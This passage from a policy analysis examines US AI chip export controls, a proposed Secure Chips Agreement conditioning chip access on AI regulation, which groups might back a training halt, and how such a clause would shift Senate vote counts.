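Some cooperation with China has remained possible under the controls. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while still barring sales of the best chips. This is some evidence against the claim that controls make agreement hopeless, although a hotline doesn't require either country to stop doing anything, and Washington had by then allowed sales of the H200.

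Pressure can't make compliance easier to check either. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because, unlike atmospheric tests, nobody could detect them from a distance. Training is just as hard to recognise from outside a data centre, so China could sign under pressure and cheat, and Washington might not know.

The leverage argument is most likely to appeal to people who want a joint pause but dislike a policy of beating China. Many of these people would like the controls better if the United States promised to lift them in return for a pause, but current sponsors would like them less.

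### Chips as a reward for regulating AI

Governments could also use access to chips to reward states that regulate AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) takes this idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that fail to meet international safeguards. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state whose AI regulation an international agency had not approved. A state that later met the standard could buy again. Few states could avoid the rule by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon goes out of date.

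He would build it in four stages. Governments would start with a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. They would then add custody records and random audits. In the third stage, new chips would carry hardware security features, which might include location checks and a form of remote disabling. Members would withhold chips from states outside the scheme only in the last stage.

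The scheme would let governments halt particular training runs. Companies would have to tell their government about very large runs in advance, and might eventually need its approval. Belfield thinks governments should stop runs that break the rules. This is much narrower than a ban on every run above a set size, because a company that followed the rules could keep training.

Conditional access might attract governments that resented the AI Diffusion Rule, such as Poland's. Belfield's scheme would give them a standard to meet instead of a ranking, and the EU's AI Act already goes some way towards that standard. Chip-producing countries might join because they fear unsafe AI systems built elsewhere and don't want companies to move to places with no rules.

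Belfield raises three objections himself:

- It would encourage smuggling and homegrown chip industries. He replies that the present controls already do this.
- States without suitable laws could see the scheme as unfair and arrogant. He expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips, to resent it.
- China could see it as another hostile measure. He replies that it would at least give China a way to regain access, which the controls of 2024 did not.

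Belfield thinks China would probably not join the international agency at first. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to a similar feature of Amodei's plans, in which trusted partners share advanced chips and adversaries go without, because a biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, whether or not their government had joined. The objection applies less strongly to Belfield's agreement, which would in principle be open to any state that met the standard.

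A more serious difficulty has arisen since Belfield wrote. He built on American developers' duty to report their largest training runs, but that duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it is voluntary. The United States would now be asking Poland or Saudi Arabia to pass stricter AI laws than its own in return for American chips, so the Dutch trade minister's complaint about a double standard would apply too.

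Belfield also takes American support for the controls for granted, writing that it is bipartisan and that the controls will continue for the foreseeable future. That was reasonable in 2024, but sixteen months later the Trump administration relaxed the rules on H200 sales to China. His last stage depends on that support surviving a change in the controls' purpose, but he doesn't consider whether it would.

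His scheme offers something to governments that now face limits on chips, but much less to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which face few limits and would have to help enforce it.

### Who might join

In September 2026, fear of AI spread well beyond the people who had warned about it for years. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses how the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the podcast host Joe Rogan ended up on the same side. Carlson interviewed Nate Soares, the president of the institute where Barnett works. Rogan interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about rapid AI progress. A post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, reached people who don't usually follow AI, and the singer Sheryl Crow was among those who posted about it.

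The writer Jasmine Sun, one of the guests, traced this to two worries that merged. In mid-August people were angry mainly about data centres, and politicians talked about those. Then new reports showed that the attack on Hugging Face had been much worse than people thought, and public dislike of AI companies merged with fear of AI systems that nobody controls. Sun had doubted this would happen, because many on the left had seen safety advocates as part of Silicon Valley and some safety advocates had been reluctant to work with Sanders or Carlson.

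Sun is an informed observer describing a mood, which is weak evidence of how anyone would vote on export licences. People who oppose data centres have no obvious reason to support chip controls, since a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China may well end up in an American data centre. They might welcome a halt because it would mean less building near their homes, but a domestic law limiting training would do that without changing the export rules.

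Conservatives are also divided. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race*, an opinion piece from February 2026, applied the label "doomer" to supporters of strict chip controls, Amodei above all. It accused Anthropic of political motives and said that limits on foreign sales could make chips cheaper for big American AI companies. It appeared five months before the attack on Hugging Face, and some of its readers may have changed their minds since. Trump has not changed his, and he responded to the September essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. A Republican senator would have to choose between Carlson's view of AI and the president's.

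Many of the people and groups most worried about AI already support the controls, including the CAIS Action Fund. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Zvi also agrees with the policy. A halt purpose might make some of these people more enthusiastic, but they would not be new supporters.

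Adding a halt purpose could drive away some current supporters of chip controls. Anthropic wants strict controls and opposes a halt, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said both in public. If Congress added a general power to stop training, Anthropic would have to accept it or turn against a law it had helped to promote. It might accept a narrow version, because Amodei wants legislation with speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. A ban on all training runs above a set size would be much harder for it to support.

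Other AI companies might become supporters. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within 48 hours, but the plan they endorsed was to keep training at a slower pace. OpenAI's concrete promise was to let independent evaluators into the company, which has nothing to do with chip licences.

Unions might see a halt as a way to protect jobs, religious groups might support one on moral grounds, and more AI company employees might follow Coxon. Any of these groups would be a new source of support for the chip controls only if it opposes or ignores them now and would support them if they could also be used to stop training. Support for a halt in general doesn't show this.

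The opinion polls Finke cites on limiting AI development are from 2023 and 2025, so they also predate the Hugging Face attack and may understate present concern. He doesn't give the questions or the sample sizes, and he notes that there is little data for most countries.

A poll could get closer to an answer by asking two random groups about the same chip controls. Both groups would read that the controls keep advanced chips from China's military, and one would then read that the government could also use the controls to stop American companies from training the most powerful AI systems. The difference between the groups would show how the halt purpose affected support. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, a difference of less than about four points could be due to chance. The poll would still be weak evidence about senators, who hear from Nvidia and the White House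 as well as from voters.

### How gains and losses would change a vote

Suppose a chip control bill has 72 votes in the Senate and needs 60. If its sponsors add a halt purpose, the bill can lose at most 12 more supporters than it gains. If 15 senators withdraw their support and 4 new ones join, it has 61 votes and survives. If 17 withdraw and 4 join, it has 59 and fails.

The 4 new votes have to come from the 28 senators who opposed the original bill. Persuading senators who already vote yes to back a halt would not add to the total. Warren, for example, already sponsors the AI Overwatch Act.

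Sanders is a more promising recruit, but he usually votes against the annual defence bill because of its cost, and a halt clause might not change his vote on the whole package. It might win his vote on a separate chip bill, though that bill would be harder to pass.

The margin is much smaller if the president objects. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators if all 100 voted. The invented bill would have enough votes with its original 72 supporters but not with 61. With 4 recruits, it could lose only 9 of its original supporters and still reach 67. Trump has rejected calls to slow AI down, so 67 is probably the more realistic threshold under him.

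People outside the Senate can change these numbers by making it safer for senators to keep supporting the bill. If Carlson persuaded enough conservative voters that a halt was sensible, two Republicans who would otherwise have dropped their support might keep it, giving the bill 61 votes instead of 59. Trump could just as easily persuade two more senators to drop their support.

The count also leaves out private negotiations between leaders, which is where the GAIN AI Act failed. A new supporter who could influence one of those leaders might matter more than several senators. Losing a supporter like Scott, whose approval the 2026 chip bills needed, could likewise do far more harm than the loss of one vote.

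If the halt were in its own bill, the chip control bill would keep its 72 votes, because senators who voted against the halt could still vote for the chip controls. The halt bill would need 60 votes of its own, starting with Sanders and perhaps Warren, and might fall far short.
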